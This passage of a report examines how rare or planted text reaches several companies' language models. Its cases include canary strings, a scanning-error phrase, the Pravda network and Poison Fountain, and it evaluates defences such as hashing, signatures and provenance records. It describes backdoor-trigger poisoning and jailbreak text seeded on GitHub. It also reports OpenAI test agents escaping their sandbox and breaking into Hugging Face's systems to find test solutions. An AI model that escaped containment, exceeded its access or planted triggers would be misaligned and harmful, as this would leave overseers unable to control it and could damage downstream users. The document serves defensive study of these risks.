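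The canary should have been easy to filter out, since its creators published the exact string and asked for its removal, but developers don't have to comply. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Google chooses not to filter on canaries. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google searches for the benchmark questions themselves, which also catches copies without a canary, and considered this the stronger method. Google's case therefore shows only that the company didn't try to remove the string. Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling, because Anthropic's public statements often imply that the company filters on canaries. An exact search would miss a copy with a line break or missing hyphen in the string, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether that happened.

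Nobody has published a count of the copies either. The original files contain at least 200, one per task, and mirrors of the files and other benchmarks that reused the string add more. That is at least the same order of magnitude as the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. But researchers kept copying the canary on purpose, which they would not do for an attacker's string.

Some models failed to produce the string. GPT-4o-mini returned a made-up hexadecimal number. When the tester wrote "BIG-BENCH" instead of "BIG-bench", it described a benchmark that doesn't exist. He made only about six attempts, but changing capitals can alter the tokens a model receives.

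A model that doesn't recite a string may still have trained on it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI by fine-tuning language models, and models that also process images, on records containing known secrets. When the secret was part of the input during training, the models could reproduce it from a prompt that contained it but couldn't recall it otherwise, even after extensive repetition. Training the models to predict the secret from the surrounding text could make recall reliable. Recall also varied substantially with when a canary appeared in training and which other canaries were around it, even though the number of repetitions stayed the same.

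Pretraining trains a model to predict every token, so canaries in web pages are the kind that models can learn to recite. Even so, these results mean that the count of four developers is a minimum.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The second case began with a scanning error. In the 1950s, the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in columns. When someone digitised them decades later, the software read across the columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". The result sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces a second origin to Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, whose English captions and abstracts contain the phrase. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

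A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym spotted the phrase and flagged it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum where scientists criticise published papers. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, he told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud. Magazinov found more papers with the phrase, mostly by teams that included authors from Iran, and suggested that it came from a two-column article published in 1959.

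To test whether AI models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. The error persisted in newer models from two developers, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Nobody seems to have published the same test on later models.

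The researchers then compared what is known about the models' training data and named Common Crawl as the most likely route. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Witzenberger said the change between GPT-2 and GPT-3 shows roughly when the error entered. This is reasonable, since filtered Common Crawl pages supplied most of GPT-3's training text, but the difference could come partly from model size. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models memorize more rare text. Anthropic doesn't publish a list of its sources, so the link between Claude 3.5 and Common Crawl is inferred from how many companies use the archive.

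Snoswell and colleagues name only four papers from before GPT-3's release in 2020 that contain the phrase: the two old scans and the two Iranian papers. Journal sites, indexes and document collections may each have held copies, so the number of web pages was probably higher. Nobody has counted them, but a total near 250 would be surprising.

Such a small number doesn't contradict the training experiments. Completing a snippet of a paper is much easier to learn than a new behaviour tied to an arbitrary trigger, because the surrounding text already suggests microscopes and bacteria. "Vegetative" is an ordinary word for growing cells in bacteriology, and "electron" is very often followed by "microscopy", so a model would only need to learn that the two go together in this passage.

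The number of copies has since grown. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, and news stories about the affair had repeated it too. The rise in the 2020s suggests that authors used chatbots to write some of those papers. If so, the models helped to spread the phrase into text that later models will train on. A planted phrase could spread in the same way without further work by the attacker if it sounded plausible enough for people to publish, which a random string would not.

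A keyword filter would easily find the phrase, but it would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. Publishers disagreed about the phrase. Elsevier at first defended it in one of its papers but later issued a correction.

### The seahorse emoji

The Unicode standard has never included a seahorse emoji, and a proposal to add one failed in 2018. Many people still remember using one. In September 2025, users began posting chatbots' replies to questions about it. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* describes ChatGPT saying that the emoji exists, showing a fish, a unicorn or a dragon instead, correcting itself and starting again. One user got an answer with hundreds of emoji. Claude Sonnet 4 also insisted that the emoji was real and offered a unicorn and then a wave. Google's AI Mode correctly answered that no such emoji exists and that many people misremember one.

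The long answers have a convincing mechanical explanation. At each step, a language model computes a list of numbers and compares it with a stored list for every token it can produce. If the computed list is close to the one for "hello", then "hello" is a likely next word. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's suggestion that a model asked for this emoji computes something like a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji". That would work for a dolphin, but no token matches a seahorse emoji, so the model outputs the closest existing one. The wrong emoji is then part of the text the model continues, and a likely continuation is an apology followed by another attempt. The programmer Theia Vogel studied these loops on her site, vgel.me, using the logit lens, which shows which tokens a model's intermediate layers point towards.

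This explains the repeated attempts but not why the models answered "yes". duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possibilities from Vogel. The training data may contain many posts by people who misremember the emoji, or the models may have generalised from the many sea animals that do have one, as people apparently did. Testing this would require training a model on text that never mentions a seahorse emoji, then asking it whether one exists. Nobody seems to have run this test.

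Shared ways of building models are therefore the best explanation for the confused answers, since chatbots like these all pick their output from a fixed list of tokens and then continue from their own mistakes. Shared data may explain the initial "yes", but the source would be a widespread human error, which can't be traced to one page or meaningfully counted in copies. Although models from at least four developers behaved this way, the case is weak evidence that one rare text reached several of them.

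Small polls show how unstable the answers are. The software vendor Opper asks several models the same question and publishes their votes. Its polls include *Is there a seahorse emoji and if so show it* and four versions of *Is there a seahorse emoji*. The table names some of the models in each poll.

| Poll | Answered that it exists | Answered that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Opper, "and if so show it" | Mistral Large | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
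| Opper, version 1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| Opper, version 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Opper, version 3 | All six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 | None |
| Opper, version 4 | Six of eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Two models |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave opposite answers in two polls, and the second time it supplied a release date and a code number for the emoji, so asking each model only once is a poor test. The error is older than the 2025 posts, since GPT-3.5 Turbo also makes it. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly got the question right, possibly because their training data included articles about the missing emoji or because they had become better at checking such claims. None of the polls included the latest generation of models.

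Model size doesn't seem to determine whether a model wrongly claims that a seahorse emoji exists. In SeahorseBench (2025), an informal test inspired by a user's post of 6 September, a sample answer from Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 7B correctly states that Unicode has no seahorse. One from the larger Mistral Small begins with yes, shows a unicorn and then states that no dedicated seahorse emoji exists.

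### From a remembered string to a backdoor

The canary is the best evidence from released products that the same rare text can get into several rival companies' models and stay there for years. The first condition for a common trigger is that it enters several training sets, and the canary did so at four companies that use different filters. The microscopy phrase is a second example, though the evidence for how it got into the models is weaker.

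Neither case allows an estimate of how often this happens, because people only notice the strings that got through. A phrase that every company's filters removed would leave no trace in the models. For every canary there may be thousands of equally odd strings that no model memorized.

The cases provide even less evidence about whether a harmful behaviour would survive post-training. The microscopy phrase comes closest to a backdoor, because a particular context sets off a particular wrong output, and this link survived post-training at two companies. But the examples that teach a model to be helpful and harmless contain almost nothing about how bacteriologists prepared slides in the 1950s, so post-training did little to target the link. Developers do train models directly to refuse dangerous requests, and that training was enough to switch off the refusal backdoor described earlier.

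The canary's presence in four companies' models also doesn't show how many more documents an attacker would need to make such a string trigger an action.

The seahorse emoji is the only one of the three that many people triggered at the same time. A question about it spread on social media, and within days two companies' chatbots were giving users nonsense. The failures clustered because people copied each other's prompt, but the fault had been in the models for much longer. Nobody planted the fault, which came from a common way of building models. Even so, it didn't affect all of them, and Google's search engine answered the same question correctly.

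## Deliberate poisoning campaigns reported so far

The canary and the microscopy phrase reached rival companies' models although nobody was trying to influence those models. Several groups have since published text, apparently to change what AI systems write. Investigators may be able to show only that somebody tried to do this. Showing that the text is in a model's training data takes more evidence, showing that it changed the model's behaviour takes still more, and showing that a trigger sets off a planted behaviour takes the most.

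### The Pravda network

The best-documented campaign is that of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites separate from the newspaper Pravda. According to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, the network started in April 2022 and grew to about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. The French agency Viginum traced the sites to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. They publish only copies and translations of material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year.

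The sites have few readers. One of the English sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the sites were probably meant for AI systems and named the tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that people in those circles had the idea, but not that the network's operators were acting on it.

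### Two audits of the chatbots

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written to extract misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a much lower figure. They entered 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern on 22 April 2025, in four separate sessions per chatbot in each city.

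| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The chatbots linked to the network about as often in both audits, so the large gap in the third row is probably due largely to differences in prompts and scoring. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to elicit a false answer, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot advised caution. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts. Their own sample is small, at 416 answers, and the results are uneven across chatbots. Gemini repeated false claims in 13.5 percent of its answers, and nearly all the links came from Copilot. Only four of the 416 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

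The team blames data voids, meaning topics on which a search finds little reliable material. Of the 34 links, 14 came from five prompts taken from NewsGuard and 20 from five prompts that matched obscure Pravda stories. The other three prompts, about claims that reputable media had widely debunked, produced none. The team argues that if the network had successfully groomed the models, the links would have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

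That argument is weaker than the measurement, because deliberate flooding would produce the same pattern: propaganda succeeds first where nobody else has written anything. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues answer that the network translates everything it finds, whereas an operator targeting gaps would concentrate on obscure stories. They may be right about the motive, but the network can fill gaps without targeting them.

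A later retest fits the data-void account. In NewsGuard's audit, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, and four repeated a claim that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, reported that ChatGPT and Copilot now called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers, though it described its test as anecdotal. By then reliable sources on the claims were available, but the companies may also have changed their models.

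### Why live search is not evidence of poisoned training

Both audits tested chatbots that could search the web. When a user asks one about the news, its software sends a query to a search engine and copies text from some of the results into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from that text. A page retrieved this way affects the answer in the same way as a document the user pastes in. The model's weights don't change, and if the search engine drops the page, the next answer won't draw on it.

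At least some of NewsGuard's results cannot have come from training. One chatbot quoted a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit in March, too soon for a developer to have collected and filtered the article, trained a model on it and released the model. Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his own website that ranked him first among tech reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. A day is enough time for a search engine to find a page but not for a company to train a model on it, so this example did not involve training data either, despite the post's title.

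Planted search results, like prompt injections, can still mislead several companies' products at once. In NewsGuard's audit, seven of the ten chatbots cited the network. A company can stop this by blocking the site, at least until the operator registers another domain.

To test for poisoned training, auditors would switch off web search, ask neutral questions, and compare the answers with those of a model trained before the campaign began. Neither audit did this. Even without search, a model that agrees with a leading question may have taken the false claim from the question rather than from its training data.

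### Propaganda in Common Crawl

DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, examined training data directly in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It counted pages from several influence campaigns in Common Crawl. It then gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base and checked whether the model continued with the rest. Llama 3.1 405B Base is a large Meta model that had not been through post-training, and its training data ends in December 2023.

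| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English pages | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Not testable, as most pages are too recent |
| Article by the Russian state broadcaster RT on alleged US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | No |
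| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Yes | Yes, in several cases |

There were only 37 English Pravda pages in November 2024. The network publishes a directory of its pages, which helps crawlers. Glassbridge's news sites load their articles with code that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive stored empty pages. It misses most advertisements for the same reason.

The RT result shows that a rival state's propaganda can pass a major developer's filters and stay in the weights. It does not show that the model treats the story as true, or that a chatbot built on the model would tell users that the laboratories exist. No one has shown that RT wrote the article with AI in mind. DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as a sign that archived pages need not end up in training data, but, as with the canary, a model may have been trained on a page that it fails to recite.

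It is unknown how many Pravda pages now reach training sets. If they passed Dolma 3's filters as often as the ordinary comment pages that Graf and colleagues tested, about 7 percent of the time, some 2,900 of the 40,000 would remain. That is more than ten times the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. But those 250 all trained models to give one response to one string, whereas the Pravda pages spread hundreds of claims with no trigger, and other pages contradict many of those claims. Pravda pages may make up a larger share of the training text in languages with less text online, and the network has sites in Czech, Finnish and Irish.

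At least one developer has acted on the risk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed EU-sanctioned domains and the Pravda network's domains from its training data. They knew of no earlier model with this kind of filtering. Other developers' general quality filters may have removed some of the same pages.

### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain, unlike the Pravda network's operators, say openly that they want to damage models. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reported on 12 January that people working in AI development had started the project. The organisers ask website owners to add links to pages prepared with incorrect or harmful information. Crawlers follow the links and collect the pages, and the organisers hope models trained on them will become less accurate.

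In a forum discussion that month, also titled *Poison Fountain*, one user said the project's message was that AI is a threat and people should push back. Another thought the aim was to make companies pay for data, since those that paid would get clean text, but others disagreed. Some hoped that worse models would give people more time, and at least one doubted that the leading developers would ever give up.

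Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on any model, or shown that its pages are in a training set. The effect is probably small. Developers can block the pages once they know where they are. If the errors on the pages are unrelated to one another, the harm probably depends on the pages' share of the training data, as in the scaling law by Subramanyam and colleagues. In that case, a few thousand wrong pages among billions would do very little harm.

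A project like this would be more dangerous if its organisers put the same trigger into every page. Volunteers on many websites would then spread the same poison, and some might not know what it did.

### Malicious files on hosting sites

Attackers can also use the sites where developers download models and datasets. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts more than 700,000 models and 150,000 datasets, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026). In May 2026 a repository there posed as OpenAI's and reached the top of the trending list. Its files installed a program that copied login tokens, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets, sent them to the attacker and deleted itself. CipherWatch's headline gives 244,000 users, which is probably a count of downloads. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a security firm, describes what seems to be the same campaign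 and credits its discovery to researchers at HiddenLayer, who linked it to malware on npm, a site for JavaScript packages. Nobody has confirmed who was responsible.

This was ordinary malware. It needed a victim to run the downloaded files and would have worked the same way if the repository had contained no model. A trained-in backdoor would run no code of its own. Researchers have published backdoored models as experiments, but nobody appears to have documented criminals or a state planting a trained-in backdoor in a popular hosted model or dataset. Since scanners for malicious code can't detect such a backdoor, the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

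An attacker would gain more by changing a trusted dataset than by uploading a fake one, and leaked access tokens have made such changes possible. TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk* reports that Lasso Security, a security firm, found at least 1,500 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords for software. The tokens gave access to more than 700 business accounts, and 655 of them allowed the holder to change files. No attack is known to have used them.

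### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the test's solutions. The break-in started with a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run code supplied by the models when they processed it. The dataset was not meant to influence any model's training.

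The agents could have altered some public datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained credentials for Hugging Face user accounts with write access and reused a public dataset repository to store files. Write access to an account allows someone to change what it publishes. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against treating access, permission to write and actual changes as the same thing, because the agents had access and permission to write.

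Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications hosted on the site. The company's later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), adds that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs, so these findings depend on how complete the logs are.

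Even a brief compromise of a popular dataset can affect many users. The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. At the rate reported earlier, the reasoning dataset OpenThoughts-114k would be downloaded about 6,300 times in that period. Nothing suggests that the agents could write to that dataset, but if they had altered it, removing the altered text from the site afterwards would not have removed it from copies people had already downloaded.

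### How far each case got

Most known cases were easy to notice because their organisers announced them, published on a huge scale or used malware that security firms look for. DFRLab and NewsGuard searched for known sites and known false claims, so they would probably have missed an attacker who placed a few hundred pages tying an odd string to an odd response. The empty last column below is therefore weaker evidence about covert attacks than about these campaigns.

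| Case | Attempt to influence models | Presence in training data | Changed model behaviour | Working trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Probable | In Common Crawl, but not confirmed in any model | Only through live search | None shown |
| RT article | None shown | Yes, in Llama 3.1 405B | The model can recite it | None shown |
| Doppelgänger site | None shown | In Common Crawl, but not confirmed in any model | None shown | None shown |
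| Glassbridge press releases | None shown | Yes, in Llama 3.1 405B | The model can recite some | None shown |
| Hot dog article | Yes, as a demonstration | None shown | Only through live search | None shown |
| Poison Fountain | Yes, openly | None shown | Not measured | None shown |
| Fake OpenAI repository | No, it stole credentials | None shown | None shown | None shown |
| Leaked Hugging Face tokens | No known attack | None shown | None shown | None shown |
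| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, the agents wanted test solutions | No altered public dataset found | None shown | None shown |

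## Tests of provenance records, hashing and diverse sources as defences

No known campaign has been shown to plant a working trigger, so nobody has tested a training-data defence against a real one. Researchers have instead counted how often people use simple checks, run filters on data they poisoned themselves, and calculated what a proposed rule would do. Most of these defences try to stop poisoned documents from entering several developers' training sets.

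### Hashing a list of web pages

Suppose a dataset is a list of web addresses. When the maintainer compiles it in March, she downloads each page and runs it through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into a string of 64 characters. She stores this string, called an integrity hash, next to the page's address. The hash for a page about baking bread begins with 9f2c. In June the page's owner lets the domain lapse, and a stranger buys it and puts a poisoned document at the same address. A company that downloads the dataset in November runs the new page through SHA-256, gets a hash that begins with 41b7, and drops the page because the hashes differ. The stranger can't write a poisoned page with the original hash, because nobody knows how to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash.

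Carlini and colleagues proposed comparing hashes to detect pages that change after a dataset lists them. This completely stops poisoning through such changes if the maintainer is honest and the downloader makes the comparison.

The check also throws away harmless pages. If the bread site's owner had corrected a typing error in June, the hash would have changed too. Carlini and colleagues measured this loss on a collection of 3.3 million captioned images first downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the check would have lost 62 percent of the images still available, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them. The loss may be even greater for text pages, since many contain a date or a list of recent articles that changes daily. Hashing only the extracted article text might reduce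 the loss, but the experiment covered images, not text.

Harmless changes are so common that a hash mismatch is poor evidence of an attack. About five months after the release of the larger LAION-400M dataset, the team found that 175 million of its images, or 43 percent, had changed. They sampled a few thousand of the domains hosting the changed images, and none looked malicious.

A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep many of these entries usable. However, most of the protection is lost, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches that of the original. The COYO-700M dataset came with perceptual hashes.

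Publishing hashes doesn't ensure that anyone checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, included proper hashes but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset, and only one per dataset could verify the hashes. The PubFig one did so only if the user ran a separate script. LAION-5B's maintainers also published hashes, but these covered the web address and caption, so the image could change without affecting them.

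Hashing would leave a more basic gap even if everyone checked the hashes, because a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded it, not that the file was clean at the time. If a Wikipedia snapshot contains a stranger's malicious edit when the maintainers hash it, every later download of the poisoned article will pass the check. Without hashing, people who download the pages on a list in different months get somewhat different versions, and a late poisoning reaches only the later downloads. Hashing protects against poison added after listing, but it also gives everyone the same copy of any page poisoned earlier, which is what an attacker needs to plant a common trigger.

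### Signatures on datasets and models

A hash is only useful if the attacker can't replace it along with the file. Digital signatures address this. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that publisher and that the data is unchanged.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a training pipeline for sound recordings that uses hashes to check its data. The program hashes each example's identifier, label and files together. It then joins these hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until a single hash, called the root, covers the whole dataset. Changing one label changes that example's hash and every hash built from it, including the root. The training program compares the root with the signed one before it loads any data, and stops if they differ. Each stage of the pipeline signs its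 output in the same way.

This structure, called a Merkle tree, also makes it quick to check one example, because the number of hashes needed grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For a dataset the size of LAION-400M, about 29 hashes would show that a given image belongs to it. Maintainers can also publish the root in a public log that nobody can rewrite. Carlini and colleagues suggest something similar for web datasets, so that a maintainer whose systems have been broken into can't quietly give one company a different version from everyone else. But if everyone receives the same poisoned version, nothing in the log will look unusual.

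*Sentry* (2025) reports that existing signing schemes can add significant overhead at the scale of modern datasets and models, and don't work with the fastest methods of loading data onto graphics processors. Its system uses the graphics processors to verify datasets and models as they load. This removes one practical reason to skip verification, but doesn't change what verification can detect.

Publishers also often sign only part of what they release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested SigStore, a widely used signing system, in a typical setup where the publisher signs files such as the model weights but not the accompanying templates and settings. An attack through the unsigned templates succeeded. Signing and verifying the whole release would have prevented it, but the paper describes this as rare on open model-sharing sites, where people treat templates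 as code that anybody may adjust. A chat template can determine which date a model sees, so an unsigned one could activate a date-triggered backdoor in weights that pass every check.

Signatures would be most useful in an incident like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, when intruders obtained write access to user accounts. If the intruders had altered a dataset, users who checked the owner's signature would have noticed, as long as the signing key was not stored with the stolen credentials. A signature gives no protection if the owner unknowingly signed poisoned data.

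### Records of where data came from

A provenance record describes the history of the data, such as who collected it, when, and how it was processed. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes signed declarations of training datasets and compares them with three existing ways of documenting what went into a model. SPDX, a standard format for listing the parts of a software product, can store a file's hash but has no structured way to track a dataset's versions. CycloneDX, a similar format, can list revisions of a dataset but can't systematically link each one to the models trained on it. Model cards, the descriptive pages that developers publish with a model, have no version tracking and nothing a program can validate.

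The lack of records linking datasets to models matters most after somebody discovers poisoned data. Suppose somebody finds in 2028 that a popular dataset published in 2026 contains a few hundred documents tying an odd phrase to a harmful command. Companies with complete records could find out the same day which of their models trained on it, and switch those models off before anyone used the phrase. Companies without records would have to test every model or ask the engineers who built them. Provenance records are more likely to shorten a failure across many models at once than to prevent the poisoning, and they help only once somebody has found the poison.

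The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend hashing data, signing every revision and keeping an append-only record of changes. They also recommend content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a media file to record its origin and edits, but caution that these can't show whether the content is true. Neither a planted web comment nor the ordinary comments around it would have credentials, so a developer who required credentials would have to discard almost all web text.

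NSA and its partners also want suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A supplier could honestly certify a dataset with a hidden trigger that nobody had discovered. The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to check data crawled from the open web avoid it until some sort of trust infrastructure exists. They call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical to prescribe exact methods.

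This voluntary guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that use AI, such as government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Few of them train large models from scratch. Developers of leading models, by contrast, can hardly do without training data from the web.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template from the European Commission. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains they scraped most heavily, which for bigger companies means the top 10 percent by amount of content. Lawmakers intended these summaries mainly for copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data, not as a defence against poisoning.

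The summaries could still help outsiders estimate how much two companies' sources overlap, which is largely guesswork today. But a list of domains doesn't identify the pages or the date of the crawl, and comments scattered over thousands of small sites would mostly fall outside the top 10 percent. Attackers can also read the summaries, and a domain on several companies' lists would be a good place to plant text meant for all of them.

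It is unclear how widely developers use signed datasets or content credentials for training text. The counts of download programs that ignored hashes are a reason not to assume that developers use a scheme just because it has been published. Banerjee and Aarne consider data auditing, including provenance records and filters, significantly underdeveloped, and they doubt that market incentives alone will fund the necessary research.

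### Separate origins for training data

A trigger can reach many models at once because developers take text from the same places, so drawing on different sources should help. The arithmetic supports this, with a catch. In the earlier example, where eight developers shared a dataset with a 20 percent chance of being poisoned and each model then had a 50 percent chance of keeping the backdoor, six or more models had it 2.9 percent of the time. Now split the developers into two groups of four, each with its own dataset, and suppose that each dataset independently has the same 20 percent chance. Six models can share the backdoor only if both datasets contain the poison, so the probability is

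0.2 × 0.2 × 37/256 ≈ 0.006,

or about one-fifth of what it was. Each developer's own risk is still 10 percent. However, the chance that at least one of the eight has the backdoor rises from 20 to 34 percent, because the attacker now has two datasets to get into. Diversity reduces the risk of a mass failure without reducing the expected number of poisoned models.

The calculation fails if both datasets come from the same crawl and the poison was already in it, because the developers then effectively have one source. This is a realistic concern, since Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb all rely on Common Crawl. Image datasets have the same problem. Carlini and colleagues point out that LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset draw almost entirely on LAION-2B-en, so a buyer who compared only names would count three sources instead of one. Datasets built from other material exist, such as Common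 Corpus, but a developer who avoided web crawls altogether would have much less text to train on.

The NSA and its partners also suggest having several distinct models vote on each output, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. That assumption fails if the models share a trigger, and customers can't tell from the vendors' names whether the models were trained on the same pages.

### Agreement across websites

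Another proposal is to trust an item only if it appears on many independent websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of a few. Carlini and colleagues suggest this for image captions but leave it to future work, and the NSA repeats the suggestion. Neither source reports a test.

The rule suits captions better than ordinary prose. An attacker already has to repeat a backdoor in hundreds of documents for a model to learn it, so the poison will look well supported unless the developer can tell whether the sites are independent. The Pravda network had about 150 sites under one operator, and a count of domains would have treated them as about 150 separate sources. Checking ownership wouldn't help against the automated commenter that Graf and colleagues considered, because it would post on sites with unrelated owners.

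Requiring sources to agree would also remove valuable text. A local history, a repair guide for an obscure machine or a page in a language with few websites may be the only source for what it contains. Developers normally remove near-identical pages because repetition wastes training time, so they would need to use the repeated text as evidence before deleting most of the copies.

### Slower snapshots

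Delay is a promising defence for sources with human editors because it gives them time to find bad edits. Carlini and colleagues considered a Wikipedia snapshot process that visits articles in random order over 24 hours, so that nobody could time an edit to land just before the copy. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so they calculated that an edit made at a random moment would have only about a one in ten chance of being copied.

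It is hard to say how much this would improve on the present system, because the two estimates can't be compared directly. The team estimates that a well-timed attacker today could poison 6.5 percent of English articles. That is a deliberately cautious lower bound, which counts an attempt as a failure whenever the timing is in doubt. The one in ten figure assumes that every bad edit lasts for the average time.

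Holding the snapshot back would be more thorough. Wikipedia could copy an article, wait a day, and then apply any reversions made in the meantime. Editors revert about half of vandalism within five minutes and about 90 percent within a day, so the wait would leave roughly a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot. Wikipedia would have to apply only trusted moderators' reversions, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good edits.

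These are calculations from past edits, not trials. An attacker could choose articles that few people watch, use new accounts to restore a reverted edit, or write text that no moderator would object to. The prose documents that planted the agent backdoor looked like routine technical notes, although an editor might have noticed an unfamiliar download address.

A delay helps much less with Common Crawl, because nobody reviews its pages. A developer could still keep new pages out of training for a year and remove any that investigators had exposed by then. This might have caught an open campaign like Poison Fountain, though the model would know less about recent events. The delay would probably only postpone an attack by someone who quietly planted a few hundred pages.

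### Less weight for anonymous text

Hu and colleagues mention preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. This could work better than it first appears, because planting a trigger seems to take a certain number of poisoned documents. If a developer sampled one in ten anonymous comments, an attacker would have to plant ten times as many to get the same number into training. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured, the attacker would need about 1.9 million attempts instead of 190,000.

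Filtering out anonymous writing removes material that exists mainly in that form, including forum answers, slang and the experiences of people who don't publish anywhere more formal. Carlini and colleagues quote a warning by Birhane and others that filtering without careful analysis can "censor and erase marginalized experiences".

Outsiders can also add text to trusted sources. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, and that DeepSeek R1 trained on it and could then be prompted to break its safety rules. If the text worked through training rather than a live search, the poison entered through a site that most developers would rate highly. Giving such sources more weight also gives more weight to any poison they contain.

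### Filtering and the recall it needs

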